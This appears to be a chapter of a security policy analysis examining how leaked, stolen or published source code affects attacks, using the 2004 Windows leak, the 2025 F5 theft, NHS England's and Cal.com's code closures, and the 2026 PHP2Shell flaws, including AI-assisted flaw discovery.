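Individual cases can sometimes show what happens when a vendor's private code gets out, which statistics on thousands of flaws can't do because they rarely include how anyone found the flaws. In February 2004, someone posted parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 2000 online. In 2025, the network-equipment maker F5 discovered that spies had copied some of its source code, along with information about flaws it had not yet made public.

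### The Windows leak

Microsoft learned of the leak on 12 February 2004 and said that nobody had broken into its network (Microsoft, 2004). BetaNews' *First Exploit Surfaces from Leaked Windows Code* (2004) traced the code to Mainsoft, a partner company that used it to make Windows programs run on Unix computers. The code was about three and a half years old and covered only part of Windows.

By Sunday, an anonymous reader of the code had published an alert, with a demonstration exploit, about a flaw in Internet Explorer 5, an older version of Microsoft's web browser. Carboni (2004) forwarded the alert to the security mailing list Bugtraq the next day, in *Exploit based on leaked code released*. The flaw was an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space the program set aside for it. An attacker could trigger the overflow with a specially made image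 and then run commands on the computer of anyone who viewed it.

We have only the finder's word that reading the code led to the discovery, but the claim is believable because the alert names the source file that contains the mistake. The alert came three days after the leak, about as long as Adversa AI took to publish a flaw after the Claude Code leak.

The alert and Microsoft's later security bulletin disagree about which versions were vulnerable.

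| Internet Explorer version | Alert of 15 February | Microsoft's bulletin of 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| 5.01 and 5.5 | Vulnerable | Critical |
| 6, original release | Reportedly safe | Critical |
| 6, Service Pack 1 | Reportedly safe | Not affected |

Microsoft replied that it already knew about the flaw and had fixed it in Internet Explorer 6 Service Pack 1, which had been available since 2002. It told people with older versions to upgrade. Those who didn't had no patch until Microsoft (2004) issued a bulletin on 30 July, 166 days after the flaw became public. Dougherty (2004), in *Microsoft Internet Explorer contains an integer overflow*, records that Microsoft received notice of the flaw on 16 February.

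The leak had therefore exposed a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in its newest browser but left in the older ones. Someone could have found it without the source by comparing the old and new versions, but apparently nobody had published it in the about 17 months since the fix. This supports the claim that exposed code makes flaws easier to find.

### Attacks after the leak

Many analysts expected the leak to cause a large increase in attacks on Windows. In eWeek's *Source Code Leak Offers Novel Security Test*, the columnist Larry Seltzer said this prediction reflected faith in security through obscurity and suggested that the leak would test it.

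Three months later, Seltzer (2004) reported in *Was the Windows Source Leak a Bust?* that no flood of attacks had come. He knew of the image flaw and had heard of one or two others of similar importance. He wrongly believed that Microsoft had patched the image flaw months before the leak.

Criminals were using the image flaw four days after his column. Kaspersky's *Beware! BMP files may contain a new virus* (2004) describes a mass mailing of infected images that installed a program to collect email addresses and let spammers send traffic through victims' computers. The attack worked only on the Russian version of Windows 2000. Kaspersky sells antivirus software and predicted that attacks on other versions would soon follow, but Microsoft confirmed in its July bulletin that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

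This is an unusually clear case of exposed code leading to an attack. Someone read the code, found a flaw and published a demonstration, and about three months later criminals used the flaw. They didn't have to find it themselves, and the demonstration probably saved them much of the work of writing an exploit. Microsoft's delay also helped them, because a patch in March would have protected many of the people they attacked in May.

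The number of potential victims mattered too. According to IT World Canada, millions of people used vulnerable versions of the browser. But the finder believed that version 6 was safe and, as eWeek's *First Fallout from Code Leak Hits the Web* (2004) reports, joked that a plan for a fast-spreading worm would have to wait. Though a joke, the remark fits the decision rule for when an attack is worthwhile, since a flaw that is easy to find is of little use to an attacker if it affects too few machines.

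Some security professionals thought the worst attacks were the ones nobody could see. Fisher (2004), in *Leaked Code Still Could Bear Malicious Fruit*, quotes researchers who followed criminals' online discussions and believed the criminals had found several new flaws in the code and were keeping them for their own use. Thor Larholm of the security company Pivx Solutions expected most of the remaining finds to stay in "private weapon arsenals". Neither Larholm nor the other researchers described a specific flaw, so their claims are hard to check.

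Seltzer explained the quiet differently. He wrote that all the leaked code was for programs on users' own computers, while most of the serious recent attacks had targeted services that accept connections over a network. He was partly wrong, because a later audit found a serious flaw in a network service in the leaked code.

### Flaws that stayed in the leaked code

An AI agent called Twinkle, which belongs to the security researcher Matt Suiche, carried out the audit. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025* (Twinkle, 2026) lists 45 possible flaws in the leaked Windows 2000 code and classes eleven as real. Four match flaws that Microsoft fixed in 2006, 2013, 2023 and 2025. Anyone with a copy of the leak could therefore have read the faulty code for years before Microsoft fixed it, from nearly three years for the earliest fix to 21 for the latest.

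The 2006 flaw was in a service for managing computers over a network, and an attacker could exploit it without logging in. A code comment dated March 1998 records that a developer had removed a length check. That comment had been online for almost three years when Microsoft fixed the flaw.

These flaws were probably harder to spot than they sound. Twinkle could compare the code with decades of published flaws, and the analysis of the code alone gave three of the four matches a confidence of only about six out of ten. One flaw was hard to judge because it depended on a file missing from the leak. The researchers who first found it had worked from the compiled program, which contained everything they needed.

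The audit can't show whether attackers found any of the four flaws before Microsoft did. Someone was exploiting the 2025 flaw before the patch came out. They might have learned of it from the leaked code or found it in the compiled copy of Windows that every customer has.

Legitimate researchers could have used the leak to get flaws fixed, but Fisher reports that many avoided the code, partly for fear of legal trouble, a worry criminals did not have. Microsoft warned that downloading the code was illegal and sent letters to people who had done so.

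There were exceptions later. Twinkle credits a researcher known as R00tkitSMM with finding two flaws by reading a different leaked Windows codebase. Microsoft fixed both in 2016, and attackers are known to have exploited one of them. But such work seems rare. Klints (2024), in *Value of the [leaked] Windows source*, asked a security mailing list why so few defensive tools had come from the Windows XP and Windows 2003 source, which was on GitHub by then.

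### The theft from F5

F5 makes BIG-IP, a family of devices and programs that sit between the internet and an organisation's servers. BIG-IP distributes traffic among those servers, and its Access Policy Manager (APM) module controls who can log in. An attacker who takes over one of these devices is well placed to reach the rest of the network.

F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that the company learned of the intrusion on 9 August 2025. A state-backed intruder had long-term access to the systems where F5 developed BIG-IP and stored engineers' notes. The intruder copied parts of the BIG-IP source code, information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was working on, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that the intruder had changed its software, and outside security firms reviewed this conclusion.

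*F5 Security Incident*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein, reports that investigators attributed the theft to a China-based espionage group. In a letter to F5, US Senator Bill Cassidy mentions access to the company's systems as early as 2023.

F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October, 67 days after learning of it. The US Department of Justice had decided in September that a delay was justified. During those weeks, the thief knew about flaws that customers did not know existed and could not patch. If F5 had announced the theft earlier, customers could have taken precautions, but other attackers would also have known to look for flaws in BIG-IP before the patches were ready.

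F5 released patches for 44 flaws when it announced the breach. BeyondMachines' *F5 Networks reports major nation-state breach* says these included the flaws described in the stolen files. A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) said more narrowly that the updates covered the "high-severity vulnerabilities" in the stolen information. By then, customers had downloaded the new versions 24,000 times, and F5 had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws described in the stolen files or sharing the files themselves.

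#### CISA's directive

The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-01 to civilian federal agencies on the day of F5's announcement. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, quotes CISA's reasoning. CISA thought the source code could give the intruder "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software", because the intruder could read and run the code to look for new flaws and develop exploits for particular targets. CISA called this an "imminent threat" to federal networks.

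The directive's reasoning is close to what security firms said after the Claude Code leak, but its warning was better supported. The attacker was a known, capable spy group that had already spent a long time inside F5, so there was little doubt about its motive or budget. The product also gives access to valuable networks. CISA didn't estimate how much the source code would help the attacker, and the quoted passage cites no attack that had used it.

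CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025) reproduces the full directive. Its main requirements were to:

- find every BIG-IP product on the agency's networks
- check whether outsiders could reach the products' management pages from the internet, and follow CISA's rules for protecting any that were exposed
- install the latest updates on most products by 22 October and on the rest by 31 October
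- install later updates within a week of their release
- disconnect public-facing devices that F5 no longer supported.

CISA's reasoning was mostly about the source code, but the October deadlines dealt mainly with the stolen information about flaws. A patch fixes only flaws that F5 already knows about, so it doesn't protect against one the thief might find next year by reading the code. The rules on management pages and later updates help more with undiscovered flaws, because they make devices harder to reach and shorten the time an attacker has to use a new flaw.

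CISA and F5 also described the danger differently. F5, which had a reason to reassure its customers, said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely. CISA had a reason to make agencies hurry, and MeriTalk quotes its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, on the "alarming ease" with which attackers could exploit flaws in F5's products.

#### Attacks on BIG-IP since the theft

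F5 badly underestimated one of the flaws it disclosed in October 2025. Field Effect's *CISA adds updated F5 BIG‑IP APM vulnerability to the KEV catalog* (2026) explains that F5 first described CVE-2025-53521 as a way to make a device stop working. By 27 March 2026, when CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws, it was clear that attackers could use it to run their own code without logging in.

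A security specialist told Cyber Daily that many administrators had probably given the patch low priority because of the original description. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) reports that more than 14,000 vulnerable systems were still reachable from the internet in April.

The October patch blocked these attacks. NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026), an alert from the New Zealand government, notes that F5 fixed the flaw when it was still classified as less severe. Agencies that met CISA's deadline were therefore protected about five months before the warnings of exploitation.

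It is unclear whether the theft contributed to the attacks on this flaw. F5 was presumably working on the flaw while the intruder was reading its engineers' notes, and someone with those notes and the source code could have noticed that F5 had underestimated it. But F5 has not published a list of the stolen flaws, and an attacker could have discovered the same thing by studying the October patch. The attacks became public months after the patch, so the attackers could have worked from it without the stolen files.

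A second flaw, CVE-2026-94127, is harder to explain by patches. Attackers were already exploiting it when F5 disclosed it on 22 September 2026, according to Paganini (2026) in *F5 BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited in Zero-Day RCE Attacks*. It was a memory error that let an attacker run code on devices with a particular login configuration. Security NEXT's *「BIG-IP APM」に脆弱性、悪用を確認* (2026) adds that F5 said it had found the flaw internally. Constantin (2026), in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, reported that more than 15,000 systems were potentially at risk.

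This is the kind of attack CISA had warned about. The attackers had to find the flaw themselves or get it from someone who had, and stolen source code would have helped. However, attackers had exploited critical BIG-IP flaws in 2020 and 2022, before the earliest date in Cassidy's letter. The product attracts skilled attackers anyway, and every customer has a compiled copy to study. Earlier in September, Markovic (2026) had reported in *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices* that attackers were hiding malicious programs in the memory of these devices.

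As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that either flaw was found using the stolen files. Proof would be hard to get, because people can rarely tell from an exploit how its author found the flaw. We know how the 2004 flaw was found only because the finder said so, and a spy agency would have strong reasons to keep that secret.

F5 could use its own records to recognise one kind of attack, in which someone exploited a flaw from the stolen notes before the October patches. It reported no such case. This is useful evidence, but it covers only attacks that victims noticed and told F5 about.

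### What the thief gained from the list

At first, the information about unfixed flaws was probably more useful to the thief than the source code. In the BountyBench experiment, AI agents with the source code did far better once they also had a report of the flaw. F5's notes may have been less complete than those reports, but engineers need a fairly exact description of a flaw to fix it.

The earlier example of a $15,000 attack, in which finding a flaw without source code costs $5,000, gives a rough idea of the difference. If flaws are 1.6 times harder to find without the source, having the code saves about $1,900 per flaw. A good description of the flaw saves nearly all of the $5,000, and probably some of the cost of writing the exploit. Someone who wanted ten flaws would save about $19,000 with the code and almost $50,000 with the list.

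A spy agency may care more about saving time than money. With the list, it could have started writing exploits immediately and had at least 67 days to use them, because F5 took that long to announce the breach after discovering it.

But the list loses its value much faster than the code does. Once F5 released its patches, the stolen descriptions were useful only against customers who hadn't updated, and any attacker could learn similar things from the patches. The source code stays useful until F5 rewrites the parts the thief copied. For a product like BIG-IP, that could take many years, judging by how long flaws survived in Windows 2000's code.

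### Public leaks and secret thefts

After a public leak, attackers, customers, outside researchers and the vendor can all read the code, but after a secret theft only the thief and the vendor can. F5's customers couldn't check the stolen code for flaws, and the only independent researchers who could were at the firms that F5 hired.

In Anderson's model, the jump in risk after code is exposed publicly fades as people search the code and the vendor fixes the flaws they find. After a theft, everyone else still has to search without the source, so the thief keeps the full advantage unless the vendor searches harder. F5 continued to pay for outside reviews and promised a bug bounty programme. Both should help, although bounty hunters normally work without the source code.

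A public leak gives the code to many more attackers than a theft does, including criminals who could never have broken into F5. The criminals who mailed infected images in 2004 didn't need the skill to steal Microsoft's code or even read it, because someone else had published the flaw. A spy group that steals code usually does better to save a new flaw for a few important targets, because if it uses the flaw on thousands of computers, someone will notice and the vendor will fix it.

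A leak should therefore lead to more visible attacks, while a theft should lead to fewer but more damaging ones. The two cases loosely fit this pattern, but two is a small sample, and secret attacks are almost by definition missing from the record.

Stolen code can also leak publicly years later. In January 2012, the security company Symantec confirmed that hackers had some of its source code, which it traced to a 2006 theft. Symantec told users to disable pcAnywhere, its remote-access program, until fixes were ready, because it feared that people with the code could find new flaws or intercept connections. It released fixes within days, and hackers posted the program's code online in February.

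Symantec gave different advice about its antivirus products, whose code had been taken in the same theft. It said their users faced no greater risk because the stolen code was old and the products had changed a great deal. The risk depended more on the age of the code and what the program did than on the theft itself. PcAnywhere let other computers connect and gave whoever connected control of the machine, so one flaw could be enough to let an attacker take over. The thieves had also had years to study its code before Symantec's warning, and its users had been at some risk throughout without knowing.

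Microsoft responded much more calmly after spies read its source code in 2020. The spies had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and Microsoft was one of many organisations that installed it. On 31 December, Microsoft announced that the intruders had used an employee account to view source code but could not change it. It said its security doesn't depend on keeping source code secret and that it plans its defences assuming that attackers know the code.

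This policy applies Shannon's maxim, and it suits a company where many employees can read the source. Outsiders can't easily check how well Microsoft follows it. The policy covers only the design, so reading the code may still help someone find mistakes in the implementation.

Microsoft added in February 2021 that the intruders had downloaded small parts of the code for its Azure, Intune and Exchange products. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and other secrets developers might have left in the files. A working password would have let them into a system immediately, whereas with only the code they would still have had to find a flaw and write an exploit for it.

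## Cal.com, NHS England and the decision to close public code

In spring 2026, two organisations that had published their code for years chose to hide it. Cal.com, which sells online appointment scheduling, closed its commercial code in April. NHS England ordered its teams to make most of their repositories private by 11 May. Both gave a version of the reconnaissance argument as their reason.

### What Cal.com closed

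Finding flaws used to take a skilled person a lot of time, and people don't have the patience to check everything. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued that these limits had protected open source companies until anyone could have an AI scan an entire public codebase. Pumfleet compared publishing source code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault".

Pumfleet also complained that each of the new AI scanning products finds different flaws, so a company can't tell when its code is clean.

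Cal.com closed the code that runs its commercial service and released another version, Cal.diy, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The two versions already differed because Cal.com had rewritten the login and data-handling code in the commercial one. Pumfleet called the decision imperfect and hoped to reverse it one day. The announcement's main example was a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the BSD operating system, and it included no example of an attack on Cal.com.

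### What NHS England closed

According to Kimmich and John, NHS England acted after receiving reports of flaws in its software through Project Glasswing. Under that programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work.

Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes internal guidance that required every repository to be private unless the organisation's Engineering Board approved an "explicit and exceptional need". Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. According to the guidance, public repositories could reveal configuration details, design decisions and other context, particularly to AI models that can draw inferences from large amounts of code.

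This worry differs slightly from Cal.com's. A repository with no serious flaw might still help an attacker who reads it alongside hundreds of others to work out how the systems connect. Mapping systems this way is reconnaissance in the strict sense, and the experiments with AI attackers didn't test it because they gave each agent one program at a time.

A spokesperson told Digital Health News that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access" while it assessed the new models. Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, called this a sensible temporary step but expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. Kimmich and John, writing in September, found that NHS England had published no threat model.

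The closure was described as temporary but has continued. By mid-May, counts of the closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to over 850. In *Public code does not stay public by itself*, Näder (2026) reported on 23 November that at least 152 more had disappeared since the start of September, and that four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code. The withdrawn material included code for vaccination and screening services, but also documentation and the code behind health statistics, which would probably be of little use to an attacker.

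AI may not fully explain NHS England's decision to close its public code. Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) shows that the organisation took down its open source policies in December, four months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. NHS England called the removal a routine clean-up.

### Discourse and the price of a scan

Discourse, a company that makes open source forum software, replied to Cal.com by promising to keep its code public. It agreed that AI had changed how fast people can find flaws. One of its own monthly releases fixed 50 security issues that its team had found in multi-day scans with an OpenAI model.

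The scans separately examine hundreds of controllers, the parts of a web application that handle incoming requests. For each suspected flaw, an agent must then write a test that demonstrates the problem on a complete working copy of Discourse. People see only the flaws demonstrated this way, usually with a draft fix attached.

Discourse estimates that scanning its whole codebase would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or around $50 on a $200-a-month subscription that AI companies subsidise. A year earlier, it spent tens of thousands of dollars on outside scans that it considers worse.

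An attacker can pay the same prices. In the earlier example, writing and delivering an exploit cost $10,000. If flaws are 1.6 times harder to find without the source, closing the code raises the cost of a scan at retail prices from $2,000 to $3,200, and of the whole attack by 10%. On a subscription, the scan goes from $50 to $80. Cal.com was right that scanning had become cheap, but because it costs so little, making it somewhat more expensive won't deter many attackers.

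#### Scanning first

A vendor can scan its code before publishing a release, so attackers should find only the flaws the vendor missed. The number missed depends on how thorough the scans are. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each scan has an even chance of catching each one. A vendor that scans once and fixes what it finds leaves 50 flaws, and an attacker's scan will find about 25 of them. If the vendor scans four times, about six flaws remain and the attacker finds about three. Four scans cost $8,000 at retail, which most software companies can afford, but an attacker may need only one of those three flaws.

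The sum also assumes each scan is independent. If the vendor keeps using one model, it may keep missing the same flaws, and an attacker with a different model will do better than the sum suggests. Pumfleet complained that every product finds different things, but that is a good reason to use several. Discourse planned to switch to one of Anthropic's models for its next round.

Scanning first favours defenders, but a company can do it just as well with private code. Discourse's own staff found the 50 issues, so they would have found them even if the code had been private. Publishing the code lets outsiders help. Discourse says that hundreds of outside developers have contributed security patches, and that its staff fix things sooner because they know strangers will read the code. It doesn't say how many serious flaws outsiders find compared with its own scans.

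It has also paused cash rewards for people who report flaws, because AI now turns up so many that it is hard to decide fairly who should be paid. In Park and Park's model, those rewards help draw honest researchers to open systems.

Discourse suspected that Cal.com's real reasons were commercial. Competitors can copy open code and sell the same service for less, users argue about decisions, and investors ask why the company is giving its product away. Discourse offered no evidence that these pressures influenced Cal.com, and it has a commercial interest in defending open code because openness is part of what it sells.

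### The British government's answer

Three days after NHS England's deadline, the government published guidance for the whole public sector, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The government told departments to keep their code open by default, although it thought published code gives attackers modest help. The guidance didn't name NHS England, but Kimmich and John read it as a direct rebuttal.

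A department can still close code as an exception, but it has to write a short threat model that names the attacker, explains what the attacker would gain from publication and describes a realistic path to harm. The exception should be narrow and have an end date, and somebody should review it periodically. An order covering nearly every repository in an organisation is hard to reconcile with these requirements.

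The government also set a minimum standard for publishing code. A repository needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, automatic checks for passwords and outdated components, and agreed deadlines for serious repairs. Passwords and other secrets should never be in the code, whether public or private.

Kimmich and John point out that the government has little power to enforce this because NHS England has a good deal of independence. Other public bodies did follow it. In September, the housing ministry published the code of a system that manages data on people hosting Ukrainian refugees. In *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, Stevens (2026) admitted that showing everyone your mistakes is daunting, but expected other departments to save money by reusing the work.

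#### Teams that can't patch quickly

The government advises teams that can't keep up with repairs to find more staff or retire the system. Hiding the code is not a substitute, because the flaws remain and the people responsible may feel less pressure to fix them.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose outsiders who can read a system's code report a serious flaw every 30 days, and the team takes 60 days to fix each one. On average, two reported flaws are unfixed at any time. If closing the code makes flaws 1.6 times harder to find, the average falls to 1.25. If the team leaves the code open and fixes each flaw in ten days, the average falls to 0.33. Closing the code without speeding up repairs would have to make flaws six times harder to find to achieve the same result.

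But a hospital service with two developers may not be able to cut its repair time to ten days this year. For a team like that, going from 2 to 1.25 is still an improvement, and closing the code costs almost nothing and takes an afternoon. This is the best argument for NHS England's decision, but it depends on the team using the time to clear its backlog and on attackers not already having the code.

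Patching backlogs are long even at well-funded organisations. Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported in May that reviewers had confirmed more than 1,500 critical flaws found through Glasswing and developers had patched almost 100. Finding flaws was clearly not causing the delay, though many of the reports were only weeks old, so the ratio should have improved since.

### Code that people have already copied

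Independent researchers archived the affected NHS code, as Kimmich and John note, so anyone who wants the version from early May can probably get it. Before the deadline, the Free Software Foundation Europe had already argued in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) that withdrawing code does not remove existing copies or stop attackers from studying the running systems.

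Closing a repository therefore hides only the code developers write afterwards. If a team replaces 5% of its code each month, about three quarters of the code from May will still be in use in November, and all of it will be if nobody is working on the project.

Closing an open product is the reverse of a leak, and in Anderson's model it benefits the vendor, which keeps the gains from past public testing while making the remaining flaws harder for outsiders to find. Suppose outsiders have tested a product for 10,000 hours with the source, and flaws are 1.6 times harder to find without it. Closing the code cuts the rate at which they find flaws from K/10,000 to K/16,000, or by about 38%. The difference shrinks with further testing but never disappears completely. After another 30,000 hours, the rate is still 13% lower than if the code had stayed open.

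Attackers can still read the old code, which has had years of public testing, in copies made before the vendor closed it. The new code is hidden but hasn't had that testing, so the vendor can't benefit from past public work on it.

Cal.com is better placed than NHS England here. It had rewritten login and data handling, the parts an attacker would most like to read, and it says these rewrites are among the differences between its commercial code and the public version, Cal.diy. Where the two versions still share code, a flaw found in Cal.diy may also affect the commercial service. Cal.com will have to fix such flaws in the commercial service first, or its public fixes will reveal them to attackers.

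### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open source programming language used by WordPress, Drupal and many websites. In August 2026, researchers using AI found flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. This was close to what Cal.com had feared, and PHP is far more widely used than Cal.com's software.

Researchers at Calif, OpenAI and the cloud security company Wiz found and reported the two flaws, according to The Hacker News, and people soon called them PHP2Shell. Willison (2026) quotes a timeline from Wiz, which used models from Google and OpenAI. Wiz had a working attack on Drupal a day after finding the first flaw, and one on WordPress a day later.

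| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz found the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reported its findings to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | The team acknowledged the reports and began work on a fix |
| 20 October | Details leaked, two days before the planned announcement |
| 21 October | PHP released fixed versions |

Honest researchers found the flaws before attackers did, and PHP then took 58 days to release a fix. Nearly half of that time passed before anybody acknowledged the report. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that the small team of maintainers had known about the bug since 2024. The affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. Outsiders can look for flaws in public code, but for years nobody both noticed this one and fixed it.

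Attackers tried to take advantage of the delay. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes requests that looked like exploits reaching its decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, puts the first attempts on 17 October, three days before the leak. If that date is right, either knowledge of the flaw had spread earlier than people thought or someone had found a flaw independently.

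The expected disaster had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that no organisation was publicly known to have been broken into through the flaws. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 exploit requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed, all on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

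Later reports leave the outcome somewhat unclear. According to the headline of Ferreira's 4 November article, the exploit was ravaging servers. But on 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", which would be an odd question if thousands of sites had been compromised. More flaws were also reported after the patches. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, covered one within a week, and Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another in late November.

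#### Why there was no wave of attacks

The outcome in October was more likely due to these flaws being hard to exploit reliably than to the code being open. Both involved errors in how PHP manages memory, and whether an attack works depends on how the server is set up. The security firm Trail of Bits built an exploit that its chief executive calls "production-grade" and kept it private. The attackers who sent those 50,000 requests apparently had nothing as good. In the decision rule's terms, AI had made the search (R) easy, but a dependable exploit (D) was still hard to build.

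An earlier case, involving WordPress, fits this reading. In July, WordPress patched a chain of flaws that a researcher had found with AI's help. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* describes several groups breaking into self-hosted WordPress sites after the details came out, using public exploits that worked on arbitrary targets. Researchers used AI to find flaws in both WordPress and PHP, which are open source, but the attacks succeeded where the exploit was easy to copy.

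Neither case shows what closing the code would have done, because there is no closed-source version of PHP to compare. The 58-day delay would have been just as dangerous in a private codebase once the details had leaked.

### When a hint is enough

The leak of 20 October mattered because AI agents can turn a vague description into an attack. Madhavapeddy (2026) had warned about this two months earlier in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. He helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language, and had received a private report of a flaw that let outsiders read files they shouldn't.

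Before studying the report closely, he pointed an AI agent at the affected code and told it only roughly what sort of problem to look for. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working exploit in under a minute. He then posted the fix publicly so that other developers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

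He concluded that automated systems watch public repositories for security fixes, and that the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready no longer gives defenders much time. The second conclusion has better support than the first. Scanners send this general kind of request to websites all day, so the timing on one server could be a coincidence. His experiment with the agent supports the second conclusion without relying on the server's logs, and it agrees with the BountyBench results on small hints. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a similar result for a published patch to React, a popular web framework.

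Open projects are more exposed to this than closed ones, because they often discuss and test a repair in public before users can install it. A closed vendor can keep the repair private until release day. Neither Discourse nor the British government addresses this advantage of private code. But a project can get most of it while keeping its code public, by preparing only its security fixes in private.

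Some maintainers think even that is a mistake. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) noted that several groups using AI had reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret. Any criminal with a similar model could have found it too, so Bachmeyer would refuse to keep AI-found flaws secret and would patch them in the open as fast as possible. In Rescorla's terms, AI has raised the chance that somebody else will find the same flaw, which strengthens the case for publishing a fix quickly.

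Madhavapeddy and Bachmeyer both want faster repairs, but maintainers are short of time. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, who received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and now faces a surge.

### Hosted services and installed tools

Cal.com's commercial product runs on the company's own servers, so outsiders have no copy to analyze when the company hides the server code. Claude Code's users always had a copy of the program. Secrecy should therefore protect a hosted service better than software that users install.

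Discourse counters that a web application is never really hidden, because every visitor's browser downloads much of its code, including many of the rules for checking input. This is true of the browser code, but the code that decides whether one customer may see another's data normally stays on the server, and an attacker has to infer its rules from its responses.

The experiments may understate how much this helps, because Yang and colleagues' agents always had a private copy of the application to attack. Someone attacking a closed hosted service has to practise on the live service, where staff may notice and block the account. That attacker can't test every suspicion on a complete working copy, which is the step that makes Discourse's scans reliable. Cal.com gave up some of this protection by releasing Cal.diy, which anyone can run at home.

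A hosted service also has more to protect. One flaw can expose every customer's data without the attacker having to target each customer separately, so attackers can justify a longer search.

Companies that run their own service need secrecy less, though, because they can repair it for everyone at once. Discourse can patch all the forums it hosts within hours. PHP released its fixes in October, and the same day Stewart (2026) announced in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* that the sites WordPress.com hosts were already protected. People who ran the same open source software on their own servers had to update it themselves, and Arghire notes that many were on outdated versions of PHP.

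For an installed tool, a vendor like Anthropic would gain more by moving a security check to its servers than by hiding the source of a check it ships to every user. Outsiders can't read a check that runs on the vendor's servers, and staff can change it the same day.
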